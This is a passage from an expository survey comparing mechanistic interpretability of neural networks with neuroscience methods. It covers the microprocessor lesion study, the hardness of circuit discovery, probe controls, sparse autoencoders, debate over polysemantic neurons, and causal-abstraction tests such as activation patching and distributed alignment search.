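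Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers had misjudged what the layers do because nobody had spelled out every step from question to answer. This is plausible, though they offer it only as a possibility. A change elsewhere in the network might also override whatever the middle layers supply. On either explanation, saying that the fact was stored there went beyond the evidence. The evidence showed that the layers mattered to the output, which is also true of a lamp's power cord, even though the cord doesn't determine the colour of the light.

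Research on speech followed a similar path. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech processing depends on, but they understood the parts of those circuits much better once they had a theory of the steps involved in understanding speech. They could then look for particular functions in particular places.

Choosing the unit of analysis is another difficulty. A researcher can describe a network in terms of neurons, attention heads, layers or directions in the space of activations, and Vilas and colleagues find that people often choose by following earlier studies. Many assumed that single neurons would have readable meanings, but turned to directions after evidence of superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. Vilas and colleagues prefer units that match the steps of a plausible algorithm. Their precedent again comes from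 speech, where a listener has to divide a continuous stream of sound into pieces. Neuroscientists studying how the brain does this found it more productive to examine rhythms in the activity of large groups of cells than to examine the wiring between cells.

The third problem is the hope that a sufficiently detailed description will reveal function by itself. Chris Olah has described mechanistic interpretability as studying models "without a priori theories", working upwards from the smallest parts. Vilas and colleagues compare this to the connectome projects, which set out to map all the connections in a brain and expected the map to lead to explanations of mental abilities. They quote a verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". The clearest case, mentioned by He and colleagues, is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in its nervous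 system, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

Vilas and colleagues give two reasons for the disappointment. First, the parts of a nervous system rarely correspond one to one with the steps of an algorithm, so listing the parts doesn't reveal the steps. Second, researchers who work without a theory still make assumptions when they choose which parts to record, what to disturb and which behaviours to watch, and unstated assumptions are harder to test.

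The comparison fits Olah's description better than it fits what researchers did. According to Davies and Khakzar, researchers had to specify the algorithm in advance for every circuit found in a realistic language model by 2024. Studies that started without an algorithm mostly used small, purpose-built models. Starting from an algorithm is risky because several different circuits can account for the same behaviour, and a researcher who finds the expected one may stop looking. In one experiment that Davies and Khakzar cite, a single network seemed to run two algorithms for the same task at once.

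Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, show why it isn't enough to study only a network's behaviour or only its internal units. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "cat". A researcher who varies the picture and records the label may conclude that pointy ears matter, but the network may not represent ears. Examining a single unit may reveal that it responds to pointy ears, even though it may play no part in producing the label. Budding and Zednik want explanations in the form of cognitive models, which must both reproduce the behaviour and identify internal states that a researcher can change with predictable results. Vilas and colleagues reach much the same position. It seems right for anyone interested in people, because an algorithm that meets both conditions can be compared with a theory of human thought.

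### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Vilas and colleagues also call for severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong explanation would probably fail. They advise researchers to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent. Researchers can check this by trying the method on a machine whose design they already know. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with standard neuroscience methods in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

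Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Engineers understand it completely. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon and reconstructed the connections among 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate the chip running old games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor at every moment, far more than any neuroscientist can record from a brain.

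The first analysis examined the chip's wiring with an algorithm that sorts brain cells into types by their connections. The algorithm found several types of transistor, some of which did correspond to different roles. But the chip physically has only one type, and the sorting did not show how the chip executes an instruction.

Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. The transistors that only some games needed belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that those games happened to need and the others did not. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by *Donkey Kong* is specialized for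 that game.

The recordings were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as if it were a nerve cell firing. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, much as cells in the visual system respond to light, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation and carried little information about it.

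Two further methods did find something true. One, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The other method condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns over time. Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, and found that some patterns followed the chip's clock and another followed the memory read/write signal. Someone who did not know the design would have learned that these signals exist, but not what the chip does with them.

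Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods find real structure but don't recover the hierarchy of instructions, registers, adders and gates that makes the chip intelligible. They also concluded that more data would not fix this. They concede that the chip is deterministic and was designed by a small team, whereas the brain evolved and its cells are noisy, varied and far more densely connected. But most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain, so they don't explain why the methods failed.

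Jonas and Kording themselves raise a better objection, that the games were poor experiments. Starting up a game involves many operations at once. If the chip had repeated a single sum, disabling transistors could have led them to the adder. They also say that knowing processors contain adders would have helped, because they could then have searched for one. People who study language models can apply both remedies, by using pairs of sentences that differ in one word and by taking candidate algorithms from linguistics and psychology. The study is therefore evidence against attributing functions to parts on the basis of broad behaviour, but much weaker evidence against intervention guided by a specific hypothesis.

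### Access to networks and the makeup of brains

Researchers who have a model's weights have the same advantages as Jonas and Kording. They can record every activation, whereas a brain scanner averages over many cells and an electrode picks up only a few. They can present the same text twice and get the same activations, apart from small rounding errors, so they don't need to average over repeated trials to remove noise. They can change one number without changing the others. A damaged brain may reorganise so that other regions take over, but a network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again.

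Researchers can also repeat a network's training, whereas they cannot raise the same child twice on different sentences. Vilas and colleagues point out that an explanation meant to cover a whole class of models should hold when the random starting weights change, and a laboratory can check this by training several copies. The check is worth making because He and colleagues cite a study in which vision models produced the same behaviour by different mechanisms.

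These privileges depend on who owns the model. The companies behind many leading systems do not release the weights. Ku and colleagues compare outsiders who study such a system to psychologists before modern brain imaging, who had only behaviour as evidence.

Good access makes a network easier to explain and does not in itself make the explanation less relevant to people. Differences in what networks and brains are and how they came about do make it less relevant, but how much depends on the level of the claim. For example, a brain has to work with cells that respond a little differently each time, and a network does not, so a mechanism that relies on exact values might work in a transformer and fail in living tissue. This weakens claims about implementation and possibly about algorithms, but it barely affects claims about what problem agreement or recall poses.

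Evolution and development matter more for claims about origins. A network's training starts from random weights, while a child is born with a brain that natural selection has shaped and that keeps growing as the child learns. Poggio proposed adding levels to Marr's scheme to cover how a system learns and how evolution produced its way of learning. Vilas and colleagues doubt that these levels would transfer easily to networks, because nothing in a network's history clearly corresponds to evolution. This difference, like the gap in training text, limits how much a model can show about the way children learn grammatical agreement.

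It is harder to judge how much a model's lack of a body matters. People know colours and sounds through their senses, but models trained on text can reproduce some of the same similarity judgements. When researchers asked GPT-4 how similar various colours are, its ratings reproduced the colour wheel that human ratings produce. GPT-3, an older model, rated tones an octave apart as more alike than some tones that are closer in pitch, as people do. Ku and colleagues present this as evidence of surprisingly rich sensory knowledge. It also means that similarity ratings cannot show where such knowledge comes from, since text written by people who see and hear is evidently enough to produce the human pattern. A model without a body might therefore support claims about how people organise colours, but not about how they acquire that organisation.

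### A limit that full access does not remove

Researchers who have all of a network's weights, unlimited recordings and a clearly defined task might still be unable to find the circuit responsible, because there are too many candidates. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets of neurons, and with 300 neurons that number exceeds the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since no one could test every subset, the question is whether a faster method always works.

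Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, answered this with mathematical proofs for networks made of multi-layer perceptrons. In one version of the problem, the researcher has a network $M$, an input $x$ and a size limit $u$, and wants a circuit $C$ that gives the same output by itself:

$$|C| \le u \quad \text{and} \quad C(x) = M(x)$$

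Without the size limit the problem is trivial, because the whole network counts as a circuit that reproduces its own output. With the limit, many versions are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Keeping the network shallow does not remove the difficulty. Accepting an approximate answer does not remove it either, because for many versions Adolfi and colleagues rule out methods that guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, as well as methods that are right in all but a few cases.

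Neuroscientists with a perfect map of a brain would face the same difficulty. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had earlier studied a few such problems on abstract networks and proved that the search stays hard even without the practical obstacles.

These worst-case results show that no general method can be fast on every network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as computer scientists believe. A particular trained network may be much easier, and people have already found some circuits, including the induction heads. Adolfi and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis suits a field that does not yet know what would make its problems easy, and that experience so far is consistent with the results. The shortcuts that researchers use often disagree with one another, and some return circuits that match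 the network on the inputs tested but fail on others. These failures are suggestive, but they do not show that real language models are close to the worst case.

Some more modest goals are achievable. If a researcher removes a network's neurons one by one until none are left, the behaviour must break at some point. The circuit that remained just before that point contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and prove that one can be found efficiently. It may include many superfluous neurons, so it is a poor summary of how the network works, but it shows the researcher where an intervention will have an effect. That may be enough for an engineer, but a psychologist who wants to know the algorithm would still have to work out which of the remaining neurons matter.

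Checking a proposed circuit on a given input is also far easier than finding the smallest one, because it only requires running the circuit and the network and comparing their outputs. Theories of human cognition are therefore useful for studying networks, because they suggest which candidates to check first. But as Davies and Khakzar point out, a search for a specified algorithm will not find an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

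## Reading what a model represents

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model chooses verb forms by finding the subject and working out whether it is singular or plural. Before testing that algorithm, the researcher needs to know whether the subject's number is represented anywhere in the model's activations. Researchers look for such properties by inspecting single neurons, training probes on whole layers, or using a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. Each method has a counterpart in neuroscience, and researchers in both fields make some of the same mistakes.

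### One neuron at a time

The oldest method is to run many inputs through a network and note which ones activate a given neuron most strongly. Neuroscientists do much the same when they put an electrode next to a cell in an animal's brain and show the animal pictures. Barez and colleagues trace the modern version to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers of an image classifier detected edges and later layers responded to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards, researchers found neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though nobody had trained the networks to do so.

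A neuron's function can seem simpler than it is if we look only at its strongest responses. *Curve Detectors*, a study of Google's 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, therefore also examined images that weakly activated the network's curve-detecting neurons. These images contained edges and angles, which resemble curves, so the study concluded that any unrelated second function must be rare.

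The choice of test images can also mislead researchers. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns against calling a brain cell a "cat neuron" just because it responds to a cat, since people chose the pictures and may have left out what the cell responds to most. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead used the recorded responses of cells in the visual system to guide an image generator in producing the next test images. This gives people less influence over the pictures, but they still have to describe what the pictures have in common.

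### Probes and the controls they need

A property can be spread over many neurons, none of which reveals it alone. A probe combines them. In the simplest case it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training the probe on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, say that the subject is plural. Neuroscientists call their version decoding. They train a classifier to tell from a brain scan what a person is looking at. (Encoding models work in the opposite direction, from the stimulus to the brain's response.)

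Building a probe doesn't require an elaborate fitting procedure. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a layman's guide to these methods, starts with the average of a model's activations over many contexts that involve cats. Subtracting the average for other contexts gives a "cat" direction. However, *stefanhex's shortform* points out that this generally differs from the direction a classifier finds when it learns to separate the two groups as well as possible, because the classifier can use other neurons to cancel out noise. The classifier's weights therefore show how to read the property, but not always how the model stores it.

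High accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. A researcher might probe for whether the subject is singular or plural in sentences that use 500 different nouns as subjects, half singular and half plural. As a control, the researcher shuffles the labels among the nouns, so that "keys" might count as singular in every sentence and "cabinet" as plural. The model was never trained on these labels, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising each noun and memorising its label. The figures below are invented.

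| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on shuffled labels | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large neural network | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Linear probe | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The large probe scores higher on the real labels, but it does almost as well on labels with no grammatical content, so it could owe most of its success to memorising nouns. The linear probe memorises little, so its 90% is better evidence that grammatical number is easy to read from the model's representations. This is why probes are judged by the gap between their scores on the two sets of labels rather than by their raw scores.

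If the researcher shuffled the labels separately for every sentence, the probe could not memorise anything that helped it label new sentences. Control accuracy would then stay near 50% for both probes and would not show that the large one can memorise labels.

### Depth and foreground in an image generator

Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. It is easy to check whether an image generator uses the information, because changing a representation can visibly change the picture.

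In *GAN Dissection* (2018), David Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that produces a picture in one pass. They used a separate network to label the objects in the pictures and searched for units that were active where a tree or a door appeared. Switching off the tree units removed trees, and switching on the door units could add a door to a building, but rarely to the sky.

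*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) examines whether Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise, represents which parts of a scene are near and which are far. Its training images were flat and came without information about distance.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from different text descriptions, using 15 denoising steps for each. They kept 617 after discarding unsuitable ones, including some that were distorted and others, such as black-and-white comic art, that had almost no depth. Since a generated scene has no true distances to measure, they used two other networks to produce the labels, one to outline the main foreground object and one to estimate relative depth. They trained linear probes on 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371, with a separate probe for each attention layer and denoising step.

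They scored the foreground probes with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted area $A$ and the labelled area $B$:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. At the last step, the probes averaged 0.85. On a copy of the generator with random weights, the best probe reached only 0.30. For depth, the average error was 0.47 in the trained generator and at least 0.95 in the random one. This control complements the shuffled labels by showing that the information was readable because of the generator's training, not just its design.

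The layout appeared early. The foreground score was already 0.84 by the fifth step, when the picture still looked like noise to a human viewer. The network that had supplied the foreground labels could not find the object in such noisy pictures, and the depth estimator failed until step 11. This comparison is somewhat unfair because both networks were trained on ordinary photographs. A better comparison probed the part of Stable Diffusion that converts its compressed representation into a picture. That probe scored 0.15 at the fifth step, which suggests that the denoising network was computing the layout rather than passing on something plain in its input.

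Chen and colleagues then tried to move the foreground objects. For each test picture they chose five new positions, shifting the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels vertically and horizontally in a picture 512 pixels wide. They kept the text and the starting noise the same and, during the first five steps, adjusted the activations until the probe placed the object in the new position. The objects in the new pictures had a median overlap of 0.69 with the target, compared with 0.46 for the originals. A similar change to the depth representation reduced the median error against the target from 1.02 to 0.63. Interventions made after the layout had formed could not move the objects effectively.

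These results are strong evidence that the generator uses the activations to compose a scene, but weaker evidence that it has a three-dimensional model of the scene. A depth map gives the distance to each visible point but omits hidden surfaces, such as the back of a car or the floor beneath a bed. Chen and colleagues also changed many activations at once, so they may have altered properties other than the one the probe measured.

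More recent work examines the shape of representations as well as their presence. *The world inside neural networks*, an overview of studies up to 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that activations in image models reproduce the spatial arrangement of objects. Representations of colours lie on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. Some representations in language models are also curved; those of the days of the week form a loop. A linear probe tests a single direction, so it could detect "weekend" but miss the loop.

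### What an image generator can show about perception

These findings suggest a connection to the theory that people perceive using a generative model in the older sense, an internal model of how the world causes sensations. The theory requires a mind to represent the hidden causes of a flat image on the retina, and Stable Diffusion came to represent distance while learning to produce flat pictures. This shows that a system can learn something about the layout of scenes from pictures alone, without anyone labelling the distances.

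This doesn't show that perception works by generation. A person perceiving interprets a scene, whereas Stable Diffusion starts from a description and noise. It also learned differently from children, who get direct evidence about distance from having two eyes and moving around.

The depth representation also may not be a result of learning to generate pictures. If a network trained only to name objects acquired an equally good one from the same pictures, learning to generate would not be specially responsible for it. A useful experiment would train both kinds of network on identical pictures, apply the same probes and controls, and test which network makes the same mistakes as people about ambiguous scenes.

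The early appearance of the layout is also poor evidence about how people perceive scenes, although it resembles the idea that viewers grasp a whole scene before its details. Heavy noise hides fine detail more than large shapes, so any method that removes noise gradually would probably settle the large shapes first.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to look for. Labeling a network's neurons one by one could produce a list of what it represents without anyone choosing the properties in advance, but many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers have also reported polysemantic cells in brains.

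The leading explanation is superposition, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates with two neurons that represent five concepts. The activity of one neuron gives the horizontal position of a point, and the activity of the other gives its vertical position. Each concept has its own arrow, and the five arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart. The network reads a concept off the activations by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's arrow.

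If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, its own reading is 1 and its two neighbours each read about 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 removes these false signals. But if the first and third concepts are active together, their arrows partly cancel, so each reads only 0.19, while the inactive second concept between them reads 0.62. Only the inactive concept then passes the threshold. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time. Most texts fit this condition because they don't cover many unrelated subjects at once.

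Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several other possible causes. In one, a network with two neurons represents two features along diagonal directions. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the network has enough dimensions to represent them without interference.

Sparse autoencoders try to recover the features in either case. The encoder turns a vector of activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder uses the list to rebuild the vector:

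$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the $b$ terms are constants that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i f_i}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

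The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises active features. In practice, researchers also limit the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every feature strength and lengthening the columns to compensate. The researcher sets $\lambda$, and a larger value leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

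The idea comes partly from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse code for natural images consists largely of edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, treats sparsity as a property that brains and AI share. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues describe superposition as a problem for neuroscience as well as AI, since a neuroscientist who records from individual cells may also be recording mixtures of features.

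Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The following year Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features ranging from immunology to coding errors (Lee 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). When Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the chatbot brought up the bridge whatever the question. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to a vision model and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when they examined single neurons.

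The size of the dictionary and the value of $\lambda$ influence how finely the resulting list divides the model's concepts, so the list is not an inventory of them. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one might have a feature for each breed. Barez and colleagues list this splitting among the method's known problems, along with duplicate features and features that never activate. A psychologist who finds 50 features for emotions in a dictionary should therefore not conclude that the model, let alone a person, distinguishes 50 emotions. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary, also notes that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

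### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had turned away from single neurons because it had misread evidence he had helped to produce. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata co-authored an influential 2020 paper on InceptionV1 and later launched OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

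Cammarata's main example is the cat-and-car neuron. He says the quality that cats and cars share is a V shape, and reports that foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. *What are polysemantic neurons* presents the usual argument against a shared quality, which is that if the neuron detected sleekness, for example, other sleek things would activate it, perhaps snakes and ferrets. Researchers had run such experiments and found that only cats and cars did. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

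Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out from one pattern to related ones as it learns. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text, a mixture that seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words there too. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him saying he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them more as gates that let some information through and block the rest.

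In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that, with help from modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether the judgements are right. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

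Mowshowitz considers the work important but cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The models, criteria and units of counting all differ. A neuron with unrelated meanings at its positive and negative ends would count as two readable poles, even though the neuron as a whole has no single meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the result "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that explaining part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might play a different role when it fires with another neuron.

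The objection about definitions is serious because people are good at finding common threads. Hyperdimensional imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then reveals that all of them are made in Italy. The example is meant to support Cammarata's case, but it also shows how easily a patient reader could find a common thread in an arbitrary list. In a fair test, one person would describe a neuron from half of its examples, and another would use the description to predict the neuron's response to new inputs. The control would repeat this with lists that mix examples from different neurons. If descriptions of the mixed lists predicted responses nearly as well, the reader would be supplying the common thread.

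Other recent work partly supports the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as the features of sparse autoencoders. This weakens one reason for replacing neurons with learned features, but a neuron can belong to a small circuit and still have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) separated the meanings of neurons in three open language models, and its explanations predicted the neurons' activity better than those from existing single-pass methods. That fits Nanda's view, and also Cammarata's if the meanings are related offshoots. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, an online essay, compares a neuron's meanings to the related senses of a word.

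Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come. If he is right, cognitive scientists could examine a model's own parts without training a second network to untangle them. But those parts would often not match human concepts. For example, a V-shape neuron helps the network recognise cats but is not equivalent to a person's concept of a cat.

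### False positives

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the scan for a response, and without a correction for the number of tests, some appeared to be active. The study became a standard warning in brain imaging, and interpretability researchers now repeat it because networks offer even more places to look. A test with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, applied to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, would flag about 307 by chance, so a search for an "irony neuron" would almost certainly find a candidate.

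A pattern can be real but come from the input rather than from learning, and correcting for the number of tests does not rule this out. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights found that the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish features that reflect learned computation from ones that do not. One possible reason is that the text already has the relevant structure and a random network largely preserves it. For example, every occurrence of "dog" starts out as the same vector, so an autoencoder can find a "dog" feature in a network that has learned nothing. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learning, but to know which, a researcher has to compare them with features from an untrained copy, which neuroscientists do not have for an adult brain.

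Two autoencoders trained on the same model's activations may also produce different dictionaries if their training starts from different random seeds. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may be an accident of the decomposition, or it may be real and missing from the other. Agreement between seeds is a useful filter, but it doesn't prove that a feature is real, because two runs can agree on a feature that merely reflects the text. The comparison with an untrained network is therefore still necessary.

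## Testing an explanation by changing a model's internal states

Comparing a model with an untrained copy can show that the model learned a feature, but neither this comparison nor a probe can show that the model uses it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes three hidden values: $a+b$, $a+b+c$ and $c$. The output copies $a+b+c$ and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can read $a+b$ with perfect accuracy, yet the network would give the same answers if someone deleted that value.

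Researchers have to change a value to find out whether a network uses it. Ablation, which removes a component, can show that the component matters. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, can test what it contributes. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, copies the activations at one location from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If the researcher is right about what that location holds, they can predict the new output.

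### Swapping a stored sum

Suppose another network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, by storing the sum of two of them and then adding the third. One hypothesis is that it stores $a+b$, and another is that it stores $b+c$. The base is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source is (4, 5, 9). If the network stores $a+b$, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the network then adds the 3 from the base to get 12. If it stores $b+c$, the swap replaces 2 + 3 with 5 + 9, and the network then adds the 1 from the base to get 15.

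With the source (4, 5, 6), both hypotheses predict 12, because (4 + 5) + 3 and 1 + (5 + 6) both equal 12. The predictions match whenever $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount between base and source, and here both rise by 3.

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---:|---:|
| $a+b$, used by the network | 12 | 12 |
| $b+c$, used by the network | 15 | 12 |
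| $a+b$, ignored by the network | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), but their test requires the prediction to hold for all pairs of inputs, including pairs that would distinguish the hypotheses.

The recipe "add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$" is a simple causal model. It is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the recipe correctly predict the effects of the matching interventions on the network. Let $N$ be the network, $C$ the causal model, $V$ a variable in the causal model (here $a+b$) and $L$ the location that supposedly holds it. For every base $x$ and source $x'$, we need

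$$N^{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = C^{V \leftarrow x'}(x)$$

The left side is the network's output on $x$ after $L$ receives its activations from $x'$. The right side is the recipe's output on $x$ after $V$ receives its value from $x'$. Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely satisfy this for every pair, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs $D$ for which it holds:

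$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\!\left[ N^{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = C^{V \leftarrow x'}(x) \right]$$

A high score can be uninformative if the causal model predicts that most swaps will leave the answer unchanged, because a location that has no effect on the answer will then score well. Geiger and colleagues therefore singled out pairs for which the causal model predicts that the swap will change the answer.

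Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after training it further to judge the logical relation between two sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT was right on 88% of new sentence pairs, and a recurrent network on 46%. The causal model, which came from logic, works out how matching phrases are related and combines these relations step by step. The researchers tried all million combinations of base and source from 1,000 examples. With probes, they could detect the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location they examined, but with interventions they found only a few locations where that information affected the answer in the predicted way. BERT matched the causal model on a substantial part of the examples, but not all, and the recurrent network matched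 it on far fewer.

### Variables that are spread over many neurons

Copying whole neurons can fail even when the hypothesis is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate this with a network that has two hidden neurons and answers "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, the neurons compute

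$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and the network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

A researcher might guess that $h_1$ holds the first input. The base (false, true) gives the activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (true, true) gives (0.60, 1.28). If the guess were right, copying $h_1$ from the source into the base would make the network treat both inputs as true. But the copy produces (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one of the inputs. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true". This shows that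 the network represents the two inputs separately, with each one spread across both neurons.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. With one source, the intervention is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\left( P_0 R\, h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\, h_{\text{source}} \right)$$

The matrix $R$ rotates the activations, $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, $P_0$ keeps the rest, and $R^{-1}$ rotates the result back. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it in small steps until the outputs after swaps match the causal model's as closely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, the researcher had to try different numbers of coordinates for each variable, but a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number too.

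Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a task that psychologists use to test relational reasoning. The network receives two pairs of objects and determines whether the same relation holds within each. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and for (A, B, C, D), where both pairs differ, but no for (A, B, C, C). DAS found separate variables for the two comparisons with up to 100% interchange intervention accuracy, while alignments with whole neurons reached at most 73%. The rival hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object scored little above the 50% expected by chance.

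### English sentences with a gap

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes several words earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Without a filler, as in "I know that the man liked", the sentence still needs an object such as "him". Many linguistic theories hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share this filler-gap structure, but each has its own peculiarities.

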